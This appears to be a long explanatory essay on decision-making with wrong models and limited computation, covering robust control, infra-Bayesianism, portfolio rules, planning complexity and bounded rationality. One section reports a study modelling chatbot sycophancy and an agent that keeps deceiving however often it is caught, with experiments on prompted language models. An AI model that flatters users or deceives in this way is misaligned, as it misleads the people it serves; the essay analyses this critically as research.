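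The closest hypothesis can change when the agent acts differently, because different actions produce different data. Esponda and Pouzo therefore define a Berk–Nash equilibrium as one in which the agent's strategy is the best one given its beliefs, and the agent believes only those hypotheses that best fit the data produced by that strategy. A learner's behaviour may never settle down, but they prove that if it does, it settles into such an equilibrium.

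One of their examples is a teacher who praises or criticises students. Performances are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the teacher's words have no effect on them. But she believes that a student's next performance will equal the last one plus an effect of her praise or criticism and some chance variation, and she learns the size of these effects from experience. She also dislikes dishonest feedback. Suppose that criticising an above-average performance, or praising a below-average one, lowers her utility by twice the performance's distance from the average.

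Students who have just done badly usually do better next time, whatever anyone says to them, and students who have just done well usually do worse. The teacher concludes that criticism helps and praise harms, so she starts to criticise some good performances too. In equilibrium she criticises everything up to 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of all performances. She believes criticism adds 0.33 to the next performance and praise subtracts 1.43. Teaching more students will not correct these beliefs, because no others she can hold fit her results better.

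Trying uncertain actions, as suggested in the previous section, does not fix this kind of error. The teacher regularly uses both praise and criticism and still draws the wrong conclusion from each.

A false model can also be harmless if it compares the available actions correctly. Suppose a worker's tax rises with the square of income, so the tax on an extra pound is always twice the average rate. If the worker assumes that the two rates are equal, he will underestimate the tax on extra work and work too much. If he instead fits a straight line with a free intercept to his tax bills, he is still wrong about the schedule. But Esponda and Pouzo show that, with normally distributed income shocks, he learns the correct tax on an extra pound, averaged over incomes near his actual earnings, and works the best amount.

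### Can AI systems get stuck in the same way?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users who are wrong. In the paper's model, a chatbot can agree with a mistaken user or correct the mistake. Users reward agreement with probability p and correction with probability q. The chatbot assumes that p + q = 1, so it cannot represent users who like both.

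Suppose a chatbot is rewarded with probability p = 0.6 when it agrees with users and q = 0.9 when it corrects them. A chatbot that always agrees earns a reward 60% of the time, infers that correction would earn one only 40% of the time, and goes on agreeing. A chatbot that always corrects users is rewarded 90% of the time and goes on correcting. Both habits are stable, although correction is much better. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only behaviour that can persist when q is above 0.5 and p is below it. An agent with a correct model would choose honesty whenever q was larger than p.

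If both probabilities are below 0.5, each habit leads the chatbot to prefer the other. With p at 0.2 and q at 0.4, a chatbot that agrees will conclude that correction works 80% of the time. Once it switches to correction, it will conclude that agreement works 60% of the time. Xu and colleagues describe this as an endless cycle. A chatbot with a long memory could instead settle into agreeing about a quarter of the time, because at that rate both actions seem equally good.

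In a second model, an agent chooses between honesty and deception. It receives 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for getting caught, so deception is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 45%. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent unable to believe this chance is above, say, 10% will keep deceiving however often it is caught.

These proofs show what follows from the assumed beliefs, not whether real chatbots hold them. The threshold is 0.5 only because the imagined chatbot believes the two probabilities add up to one.

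The experiments tested six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, without retraining them. Each model made 50 choices in a row, each time from a prompt listing its last ten choices and rewards. As predicted, the models mostly corrected users when only correction earned a high reward, varied widely from run to run when both actions did, and switched most often when neither did. But an agent that repeats rewarded actions and switches after a failure would produce a broadly similar pattern, so the results are weak evidence for the theory's account of the models' beliefs.

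In the deception experiment, the prompts told the models to be overconfident, pessimistic or uncertain about the risk. Models told to be overconfident deceived almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. This shows that an instruction can outweigh evidence in a model's prompt, but not that training would give a model the same fixed belief.

### Preparing for the worst model

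An agent that doubts its models can choose an action that would be acceptable under any of them. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms for the best-known rule of this kind, maxmin expected utility. The agent keeps a set Q of models and values an action f at

V(f) = min over q in Q of E_q[u(f)],

where E_q[u(f)] is the action's expected utility according to model q. It then picks the action with the highest V. It needs no probabilities for the models themselves.

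Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted a second rule from robust control, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to work even when the model of the machine is slightly wrong. The agent starts from one benchmark model q and imagines an opponent who can replace it with any other distribution p, but must pay for the change. The action is worth

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λR(p‖q) },

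where R is relative entropy and λ is the price. For a given benchmark this equals −λ ln E_q[exp(−u(f)/λ)]. A high λ makes changes expensive, so the rule approaches expected utility. As λ approaches zero, the agent considers only the worst outcome that q allows.

Suppose action A is worth 10 if model 1 is right and −20 if model 2 is right, while action B is worth 4 under model 1 and 3 under model 2. A has the higher expected utility if the probability of model 1 is above 23/29, or about 0.79. The table assumes that the agent gives model 1 a probability of 0.9, which robust control uses as its benchmark.

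| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 7.0 | 3.9 | A |
| Robust control, λ = 100 | 6.6 | 3.9 | A |
| Robust control, λ = 10 | −0.7 | 3.9 | B |
| Maxmin | −20 | 3 | B |

The agent switches from A to B at a λ of about 19. The probability that the imagined opponent gives to model 2 when the agent considers A indicates how cautious each setting is. This probability is 10% in the benchmark, 13% when λ is 100 and 69% when λ is 10.

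The table still assumes that one of the two models is right. If A would really be worth −50, a maxmin agent whose set lacks that possibility has no protection against it. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give axioms for a rule that Hansen and Sargent had proposed for this situation:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + λ · min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }.

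The opponent can now choose a distribution outside the set, with a penalty that increases with its distance from the nearest model in the set. If the penalty is infinite, the rule reduces to maxmin.

This rule combines two kinds of caution, which *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) separates. An agent may worry about which of its models is closest to the truth, and it may worry that all of them are wrong. To allow for all of them being wrong, it could evaluate every action robustly under each model. It could then average the results, instead of taking the lowest, to deal with its uncertainty about which model is closest.

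However, this does not protect the agent against events that all its models rule out, which are the surprises that make a world large. Relative entropy is infinite when p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q, so the opponent can never choose such a p. The agent is protected only against wrong probabilities for events that its models include.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

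Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 for agents whose environment is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything that could happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and can be true without describing the environment fully. For example, the hypothesis "The reservoir never overflows if I release 30 million cubic metres before every storm" covers every environment in which that is true, without specifying anything about clouds or soil.

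*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes hypotheses that go further in this direction. Each hypothesis recommends one action for each situation and states only that the action's reward, plus a value assigned to the next state, will average at least a certain amount. It makes no prediction about any other action.

If the agent gives hypothesis Hᵢ a prior weight of ζᵢ, it values a policy π at

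V(π) = Σᵢ ζᵢ · min over μ in Hᵢ of E_μ,π[u].

The rule takes the worst case within each hypothesis and averages across hypotheses. If each hypothesis contains only one distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and an agent that gives model 1 a weight of 0.9 chooses A. If one hypothesis contains both models, the rule is maxmin, and the agent chooses B.

The theory is meant to guarantee that the agent will eventually do about as well as if it had known from the start which hypothesis was true. This still requires some hypothesis to be true, so it weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. The hypotheses must also be learnable, which they aren't if, for example, the agent can find out that an action is disastrous only by taking it. Even a true hypothesis may guarantee very little. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case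 Robustness* (2026) claims an advantage in the worst case, which is what these agents are designed for, but an advantage there doesn't show how well they do on average.

### Is planning for the worst too cautious?

A maxmin agent would choose B even if A were worth ten million under model 1. A robust-control agent can do the same. With λ at 10 and a 10% benchmark probability for model 2, it values B at 3.9 and A at no more than about 3.0, whatever A pays under model 1.

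The minimax regret rule avoids this. For each action, the agent calculates the most it could fall short of the best action under the same model, then picks the action with the smallest such shortfall. In the original example it picks B, which could fall short by at most 6, while A could fall short by 23. It would switch to A if A were worth more than 27 under model 1.

Defenders of maxmin can answer that caution is appropriate when a mistake is irreversible, and that an agent should drop models from its set as evidence counts against them. But the agent's decisions then depend almost entirely on which models are in the set. Maxmin values each action at its worst conceivable outcome if the set contains every possible distribution, and makes the agent no safer than before if the set contains too few. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) makes the related point that the recommendations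 of robust control depend on the benchmark model. An economist who observes only someone's behaviour cannot work out both the benchmark and the degree of caution behind it.

The same objection applies to Bayesians, since a prior is no easier to justify in a large world. Hansen and Sargent propose using the data to set λ, so that the opponent can make only changes that would be hard to detect in the available records. An agent can also calculate how much its decision depends on the uncertain number. If a dam operator knows that A is the right choice only when model 1 has at least a 79% chance, the operator may not need to settle whether the chance is 40% or 60%.

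### Plans that fall apart halfway

An agent that uses maxmin may make a plan and then abandon it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent wins £100. If not, the agent bets on red or black and wins £100 if the bet is correct.

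Before the draw, the agent compares two plans. If it plans to bet on black, it wins with any black or yellow ball, a known chance of 60 in 90. If it plans to bet on red, it wins with any red or yellow ball, and the chance could be as low as 30 in 90. It therefore plans to bet on black. Then it learns that the ball is not yellow. There may be no black balls, while the chance of red is now at least one in three, so the agent switches to red. If it foresees this switch, it would pay not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

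Economists can prevent the switch by enlarging the set of models to pair every possible chance of yellow with every possible chance of black among the remaining balls. The agent then plans from the start to bet on red. But the enlarged set includes a model in which the urn holds 90 red balls, which the agent knows is false.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the switch in another way. When it updates, it keeps track of what it would have won under each model if events had gone differently. If there are few black balls, there are many yellow ones, so the agent was likely to win anyway. When those possible wins are counted, black still scores 60 in 90 and the agent keeps to its plan. The drawback is that its bet now depends on a prize it can no longer win.

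Binmore's account of large worlds suggests that changing a plan is not always a fault. An agent that could not think through every possibility in advance may notice an implication only when new information arrives, and it would be foolish to ignore that implication. This doesn't justify changing plans in the urn example, because the urn is small enough to analyse completely.

### When equal shares beat optimisation

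A simple rule that needs no estimates avoids estimation error. The most famous test of such a rule comes from investment. In 1952 Harry Markowitz showed how to choose the portfolio with the best balance of expected return and risk, given each asset's average return and how the returns vary together. Investors have to estimate these numbers from past prices. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the rule of dividing money equally among all assets with 14 models for choosing portfolios, including several designed to cope with estimation error. None of the 14 consistently did better than equal shares across seven sets of real data.

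*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006), an earlier draft, shows how a small estimation error can do so much damage. In its example, two assets each return 8% a year on average with a volatility of 20%, and their returns have a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9%, Markowitz's method tells her to put 635% of her money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means borrowing and selling large amounts of the second asset. She expects to earn about 14%, but will actually earn 8% on average, the same as with equal shares, with a higher volatility of 26%.

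DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data Markowitz's method would need to beat equal shares, using figures typical of the American stock market. With 25 assets it would need about 3,000 months, and with 50 assets more than 6,000 months, or 500 years. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. In simulations, the more sophisticated models also needed very long records.

Collins, in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, notes that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer uses this study to illustrate the power of simple rules, but finds that the academic evidence is messier. DeMiguel and colleagues say they use equal shares as a benchmark and do not recommend them as a strategy. They expect optimisation to do better when there are few assets, a long record, and a large gap between the best portfolio and the equally weighted one.

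Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the test with data up to 2023. Again no strategy beat equal shares on every dataset, but more strategies beat them on some. Performance was measured by the Sharpe ratio, the return above the safe interest rate divided by volatility. For a set of American industries, Markowitz's method had a monthly ratio of 0.55 when it was given the returns in advance, but only 0.06 on new data, compared with 0.22 for equal shares. For a set of 24 portfolios, mostly grouped by company size and value, its ratio on new data was 0.42, compared with 0.19 for equal shares. Using longer records or trading less often did not produce a strategy that beat equal shares on every dataset.

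These datasets also somewhat favour splitting money equally, because most of the assets are portfolios of many companies, which differ less in risk than individual stocks do. An equal split would be a poor choice between assets with very different risks, such as a government bond and a lottery ticket.

Maxmin also justifies the equal-shares rule. If an investor has no information that distinguishes the assets, then for any model in her set where one asset does better than another, the set also contains a model where they swap places. An unequal portfolio is exposed to the model where its largest holdings do worst, and no portfolio has a better worst case than the equal one. Information that distinguishes the assets breaks this symmetry, and DeMiguel and colleagues recommend looking for better ways to estimate returns. A superintelligence could use company accounts, news and many other sources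 as well as past prices, but it could not obtain 500 years of prices from a younger market.

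## Could the best plan be computed if the model were perfect?

Suppose an agent knows the exact rules of its environment, including the correct probability of every chance event. Finding the best policy is then purely a matter of calculation. The amount of calculation depends mainly on how much of the environment the agent can see and how far ahead it plans.

### Working backwards

Because a policy has to cover every sequence of observations, the number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of steps planned. Suppose an agent has 10 possible actions at each step and makes one of 10 possible observations after each action. To plan three steps, it must choose a first action, a second action for each of the 10 possible observations, and a third for each of the 100 possible pairs of observations. That is 111 choices among 10 actions, which gives 10¹¹¹ possible policies. A fourth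 step raises the number to 10¹¹¹¹.

An agent that can always see the full state of the system doesn't have to go through this list. How the system reached its present state no longer matters, so the agent needs only the best action for each state at each step. It can find these by dynamic programming, which starts at the end. The agent works out the best final action for every state, uses the results to find the best action one step earlier, and continues back to the present. If Vₜ(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s with t steps left, then V₀(s) is zero and

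Vₜ(s) = max over a of { R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a)·Vₜ₋₁(s′) }.

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. With 10 states and 10 actions, each step takes about 1,000 multiplications, so three steps take about 3,000 and a fourth adds only about 1,000.

This works well until there are too many states. If an operator distinguishes 100 water levels in one reservoir, a chain of ten reservoirs has 10²⁰ possible states, although its description is only about ten times as long as that of one reservoir. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000) reports that for some systems with very compact descriptions, no algorithm can compute the optimal policy in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length.

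### When part of the state is hidden

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

| Planning problem | Class | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, visible state | P-complete | A computer can solve it in polynomial time |
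| One agent, partly hidden state, fixed number of steps | PSPACE-complete | A computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, but the known methods take exponential time |
| Several agents with separate observations, fixed number of steps | NEXP-complete | A computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, but finding one probably takes longer |
| One agent, partly hidden state, no fixed end | Undecidable | No algorithm gives the right answer in every case |

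Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved the first two results. They also concluded that planning with a visible state is probably hard to speed up by dividing the work among many processors, unless the system is deterministic.

An agent that cannot see the whole state has to use everything it has observed so far. It can summarise this history as a belief state, the probability of each state the system might be in, and apply dynamic programming to beliefs. But different histories usually lead to different beliefs. With 10 actions and 10 observations, the number of possible beliefs can grow a hundredfold with each step, to 10,000 before the third action and 10²² before the twelfth. This is far better than listing 10¹¹¹ policies, but it is still exponential growth. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty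 to this growing set of histories, which a belief state "summarises without shrinking".

Nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time method for PSPACE-complete problems, though most experts would be very surprised if one existed. An agent can make the search easier by considering only policies with short descriptions. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places this restricted problem in a class between NP and PSPACE. NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The restricted problem probably still takes exponential time in the worst case, and the best short policy may be worse than the best policy overall.

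### Agents that cannot share what they see

Suppose two operators control two dams on the same river and can't communicate. They want the same outcome, but each sees only the gauges at their own dam. The best release upstream depends on what the downstream operator will do, which depends on readings the upstream operator hasn't seen. They have no shared belief state to plan from, so they need to choose two whole policies that work well together. In the three-step example, there are 10²²² possible pairs of policies.

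Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that decentralised control problems are NEXP-complete with only two agents, even if the agents' combined observations would reveal the full state. Their proof starts from the puzzle of tiling a huge square board when only certain tiles may lie next to each other. A board with 2²⁰ squares on each side takes only a few symbols to describe, but a solution has to specify about a trillion tiles. In the planning problem, each agent learns the position of one random square and must name a tile for it. The agents can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they both work from the same valid tiling. Finding their best policies therefore reveals whether a valid tiling exists, and deciding that is NEXP-complete.

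This difficulty does not depend on an open conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time method can solve every problem in NEXP. It arises because the agents are separated. If the operators could share every observation at once, they would face a single agent's planning problem, as would a superintelligence that controlled both dams from one computer. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that adding communication did not reduce the worst-case complexity in the classes of problems they studied. Both results can hold if sending messages uses resources or the messages are incomplete, because the agents then have to plan what to communicate and when. They also found useful special cases that can be solved in polynomial time, among problems in which the agents work towards a definite goal and do not affect each other's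 movements or observations.

Agents with different goals may have no single best plan. They can look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one in every two-player game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that finding an equilibrium becomes easy in an ordinary one-round game if the players accept a correlated equilibrium, in which a go-between recommends an action to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.

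### Plans with no fixed end

*On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that planning can be undecidable if the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed limit on the number of steps. For example, no algorithm can determine in every case whether any plan has a chance of success above a given threshold, though a computer may answer the question in many individual cases.

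An agent can often avoid this problem by settling for a nearly optimal plan. Suppose each step brings a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent values each step's reward 1% less than the one before. The total can't exceed 100, and everything after the first 688 steps adds less than 0.1. The best plan for those steps therefore comes within 0.1 of the best possible total, although finding it may take exponential time. For some problems without discounting, even approximating the best plan is undecidable.

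### A ball that runs programs

Undecidability goes back to 1936, when Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. Determining this is called the halting problem. Suppose a checker could solve it. A programmer could use the checker to build a new program that runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program, so no such checker can exist.

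*Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) showed that the same problem can arise with a single ball bouncing between fixed walls. The digits of the ball's position represent a computer's memory. As the ball bounces, the walls change a few of the digits and shift the rest left or right, which is enough to run any program. The ball enters a certain region only if the program stops. So no algorithm can tell, for every starting point, whether the ball will ever enter that region, even when given the exact starting point.

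Unlike Moore's systems, the insect population in the section on chaos is unpredictable only because nobody can count it exactly. A forecaster who knew the starting population x₀ perfectly could calculate the population after t years as sin²(2ᵗ·arcsin √x₀), without calculating the years in between. Moore's systems have no general shortcut of this kind, although nearby paths typically separate more slowly than exponentially. Long-run averages such as the Lyapunov exponent are also impossible to compute in general.

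Moore's ball needs three dimensions. *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete* (Miranda and Ramos, 2025) proved that a ball on a flat table is enough, but the table's walls need infinitely many ripples. The pieces of wall that handle each memory cell are much smaller than those for the previous cell. If the paper's unit of length were a metre, the pieces for the seventh cell from the start would be about a tenth of an atom wide.

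Real objects can't have such walls. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025), David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, considers these results profound but thinks they have no implications for humans. Moore replies that dismissing infinite problems because life is finite is "sort of solipsistic". Scientists rely on infinite idealisations, for example when they treat the ocean as a continuous fluid.

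For someone making a plan, the lack of a deadline matters more than the infinite detail. It may be undecidable whether a ball will ever reach a region, but a computer with the exact rules and starting point can determine whether it will do so within a thousand bounces by calculating them. The results also don't rule out solving particular cases. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that no general method can determine, for every possible material, whether it has an energy gap, which is a minimum energy needed to disturb it from its lowest state. Quanta Magazine points out that physicists may still be able to calculate the gap for copper.

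### Is simulation the only way to find out?

In the 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed a limit that would also apply to questions with a deadline. He called a system computationally irreducible if finding its state after n steps takes at least as much calculation as following all n steps. His main examples were cellular automata, rows or grids of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours.

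Moore proved his undecidability result, but Wolfram's claim that most complex systems are irreducible is a conjecture. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that irreducibility also has to be defined carefully. If a shortcut is defined as a method that avoids every intermediate state, then a method that passes through slightly altered versions of those states would count as one, even if it saved no work.

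Zwirn and Delahaye prove a narrower result, that nobody can greatly speed up a universal computer, one that can run any program. Some problems can be solved in slightly more than n² steps but not in n². A much faster universal computer would solve them within n² steps, which is a contradiction. *A Functorial Perspective on (Multi)computational Irreducibility* (2023) goes further and calls it straightforward to prove that any computation able to run every program is irreducible. But a proof about all the programs a system could run does not show that a particular run lacks a shortcut, and nobody has shown that forecasting tomorrow's storm is one of the hard cases.

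An irreducible system may also become predictable if the forecaster needs less detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells of one-dimensional automata into blocks and looked for simpler rules that the blocks would follow. They found such rules for automata of every type in Wolfram's classification, including some thought to be irreducible. This supports the view in *Mastering Uncertainty* that irreducibility depends on the level of description, at least for these simple systems. But the blocks may also follow an irreducible rule, so grouping cells does not always provide a shortcut.

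Even without a shortcut, an agent can predict a system by simulating it faster than it evolves, as weather services do every day.

### Can an agent calculate its own prediction horizon?

In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) combines undecidability with chaos to argue that no agent can calculate its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment. To do so, the agent would have to check its forecasts for all starting states and all future times. Ganguly connects this task to the halting problem and to Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

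The argument does not go through. Ganguly's paper contains essentially the same horizon formula as the section on chaos, and an agent can apply it whenever it knows the Lyapunov exponent and the size of its errors. If the agent knows the environment's exact rule, it can also compare that rule with its own forecasting method for one step, then two, and so on, until the largest error exceeds what it can tolerate. Under Ganguly's assumption that errors keep growing exponentially, this check has to end. (The agent may be unable to settle a borderline case in which the largest error exactly equals the tolerance.)

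To prove that the horizon is uncomputable, Ganguly would have to show how to turn any program into an environment where anyone who knew the horizon could tell whether the program stops. The paper gives only a proof sketch, which doesn't include this construction. Gödel's theorem doesn't replace it, because an agent that cannot prove its own consistency may still be able to prove that a particular forecast error stays small.

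A similar claim, that no method can calculate an agent's horizon in every environment, is true for a simpler reason. Suppose an environment contains a pointer that wobbles chaotically, but always by less than the agent can tolerate, and a computer that rings a bell if its program ever stops. An agent that always forecasts silence will be right forever if the program never stops, so calculating its horizon for every possible program would require solving the halting problem, which no method can do. An outside observer would have the same difficulty, so the result isn't specific to chaos or self-knowledge. In practice, an agent can estimate its horizon by comparing its past forecasts with what happened.

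### How fast could a computer be?

Lloyd (2000) calculated how fast any computer could work under the known laws of physics in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. A quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/(2E) to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2E/(πħ) operations per second, whether in series or in parallel. For one kilogram of matter, counting all of its mass as energy (E = mc²), this limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Lloyd stresses that engineers may never reach it.

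At one policy per operation, this computer would need about 6 × 10⁵² years to list the 10¹¹¹ policies for three steps. Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the same limits to all the matter in the universe. Roughly 10⁵³ kilograms of ordinary matter, computing at the maximum rate since the Big Bang, would have performed about 10¹²¹ operations. That is enough to list the policies for three steps, but not the 10¹¹¹¹ policies for four.

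Searching through belief states is a fairer test than listing policies, since nobody would plan by listing them. The search grows a hundredfold with each step. Even if evaluating one belief took only one operation, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second, about as many as a leading scientific supercomputer, could plan only 12 steps ahead in a day. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer could plan 28. The number of steps is roughly log C / log b, where C is the number of operations and b is the growth factor per step. The length of a plan therefore grows only logarithmically with computing power, just as the length of a forecast of a chaotic system does with the precision of measurements.

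A better search method can lengthen the plan almost as much as this increase in speed. If the agent can rule out enough bad options to reduce b from 100 to 10, the ordinary supercomputer can plan 23 steps ahead.

### Playing Go without solving it

The board game Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than Lloyd's universe-sized computer could have examined. Computers have found perfect play only on very small boards, such as 5 × 5. But in 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one on the full 19 × 19 board. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, so it could concentrate on a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, looked at about 1,600 continuations before each move in its practice games.

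A program can play better than any human and still not play perfectly. In 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human professional. He used a tactic that another program had discovered by playing against KataGo. KataGo had learned to play very well in the positions that usually came up, but it still had weaknesses that an opponent could exploit.

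Many other hard problems have good approximate solutions. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every place on a list and returns to the start. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds it. Yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million towns and villages around the world and proved that it is less than 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. This is consistent with the complexity results, which concern the worst cases and the exact optimum. For some other problems, finding even a rough approximation is as hard as finding an exact solution in the worst case.

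Go is also an unusually convenient problem. Its rules are exact, both players can see the whole board, and a program can easily play millions of practice games. AlphaGo's success shows that an enormous number of possibilities does not by itself prevent superhuman decisions. It is weaker evidence about economies, because economic planners have neither exact rules nor millions of practice runs.

### Why there can still be better planners

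In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all search methods that never test the same option twice perform equally well on average over every possible way of assigning values to the options. Suppose there are three plans, each either good or bad, which makes eight combinations. An agent that tests two of the plans will find at least one good plan in six of the eight combinations, whichever two it tests. The result of the first test does not help it choose the second, because each remaining plan is good in exactly half of the combinations still possible.

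But almost all of the possibilities in this average have no pattern to exploit. We can write a list of 1,000 plans, each good or bad, as a string of 1,000 binary digits. Fewer than one in a million such strings has a description 20 digits shorter than the string itself, by a counting argument that Zwirn and Delahaye give. Real problems usually do have a pattern. Releasing 31 million cubic metres from a reservoir has nearly the same effect as releasing 30 million, so a dam operator who knows one result can estimate the other.

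The theorems also apply to people, who do better than random search at many tasks, so the theorems are no evidence that human planning is close to the best possible. They imply that a method that does better than random search on some problems must do worse than it on others, so an agent needs assumptions that suit its environment. AIXI, an idealised agent described in the next section, assumes that worlds with short descriptions are more likely.

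## What is rational for an agent with limited computation?

An agent that can't compare every plan has to decide when to stop looking. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon suggested that real decision-makers set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. He later named this satisficing.

The best aspiration level depends on the cost of looking. Suppose a water company evaluates plans for its reservoirs one at a time. A plan is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points, and each evaluation is exact but costs 2 points. If the best plan so far is worth z, the next one beats it with probability (100 − z)/100, and when it does, it is better by (100 − z)/2 on average. One more evaluation therefore brings an expected gain of

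(100 − z)²/200.

This equals the cost of 2 points when z is 80, so the company should stop as soon as it finds a plan worth at least 80.

| Stop at a plan worth | Average number of evaluations | Average value of the plan | Average after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 75 | 71 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 80 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 57.5 |

The company would do worse if it fixed the number of evaluations in advance. The best fixed number is six, which leaves about 74 points after costs.

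If each evaluation subtracts c points from the agent's score, the best threshold for accepting a plan is 100 − √(200c). Reducing c by a factor of a hundred would raise the threshold to 98 and the agent's average final score from 80 to 98. Reducing c to zero could add at most 2 more points. If plans have no maximum value, further reductions in c keep raising the average score, but the gains may be slow. For example, if the chance that a plan is worth more than z is e^(−z/20), each tenfold reduction in c adds 46 points, the same kind of logarithmic return as in forecasts of chaotic systems.

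### Deciding how long to think

To calculate the threshold of 80, the company had to know how much plans vary and what an evaluation costs. Finding this out takes time, and so does deciding whether it is worth finding out. Taken literally, the requirement to think for the best length of time leads to an infinite regress.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed "type II rationality", which means maximising expected utility after subtracting whatever is lost by deliberating. For example, the dam operator in the first section faced a 30% chance of a severe storm and averaged 79 points by releasing 30 million cubic metres. Suppose the operator thinks a finer simulation, run on the same readings, is equally likely to change the 30% to 10% or to 50%. At 10% the operator would keep the water and average 85 points, and at 50% would release 30 million and also average 85. The simulation is therefore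 worth 6 points, and the operator should run it if the delay would lose fewer points than that. If it could only change the 30% to 20% or 40%, the operator would release 30 million either way, so the simulation would be worth nothing.

But the operator needs some idea of what the simulation might show before running it. Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best calculation is often harder than making the original decision. A type II chess program would examine exactly the positions that lead it to the best move it can find within the time limit, but working out which positions those are could take much longer than choosing a move. Good's own procedure for chess was simple and nearly practical, but far from optimal.

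Programmers usually end the regress with an approximation. In 1987 Eric Horvitz described flexible algorithms, which give better answers the longer they run. A chess program can search one move ahead, then two, then three, and play the best move it has found when time runs out. It then only has to decide whether to keep searching, and a rough rule may be good enough for that, though nobody has shown that such rules are the best possible.

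### The best program for a given machine

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by asking for the best program instead of the best action or the best calculation. Let M be a machine, L the set of programs it can run, and E a set of environments with a probability for each. If V(l, M, E) is the average utility that results when M runs program l in those environments, a bounded-optimal agent runs

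l* = the program l in L with the highest V(l, M, E).

Computation time needs no separate penalty. The environment keeps changing while the program runs, so a program that computes for too long scores badly.

A perfectly rational agent would follow the best possible policy, even if no machine could carry it out in time. In tournament chess, a program that calculated perfect play might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. But a computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs (2 to the power of 67 million), so at least one must have the best average score in tournament games.

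Russell and Subramanian give a provably correct way to find the best program for a simple agent that handles one task at a time and has several methods, each with a known running time t and average quality q. If the deadline is fixed, the agent should use the highest-quality method that finishes in time. If each second of running time reduces the value of the result by c, it should use the method with the highest q − ct. If the deadline is uncertain but a signal announces its arrival, the best program may run several methods in order of increasing quality and use the best answer it has when the signal comes.

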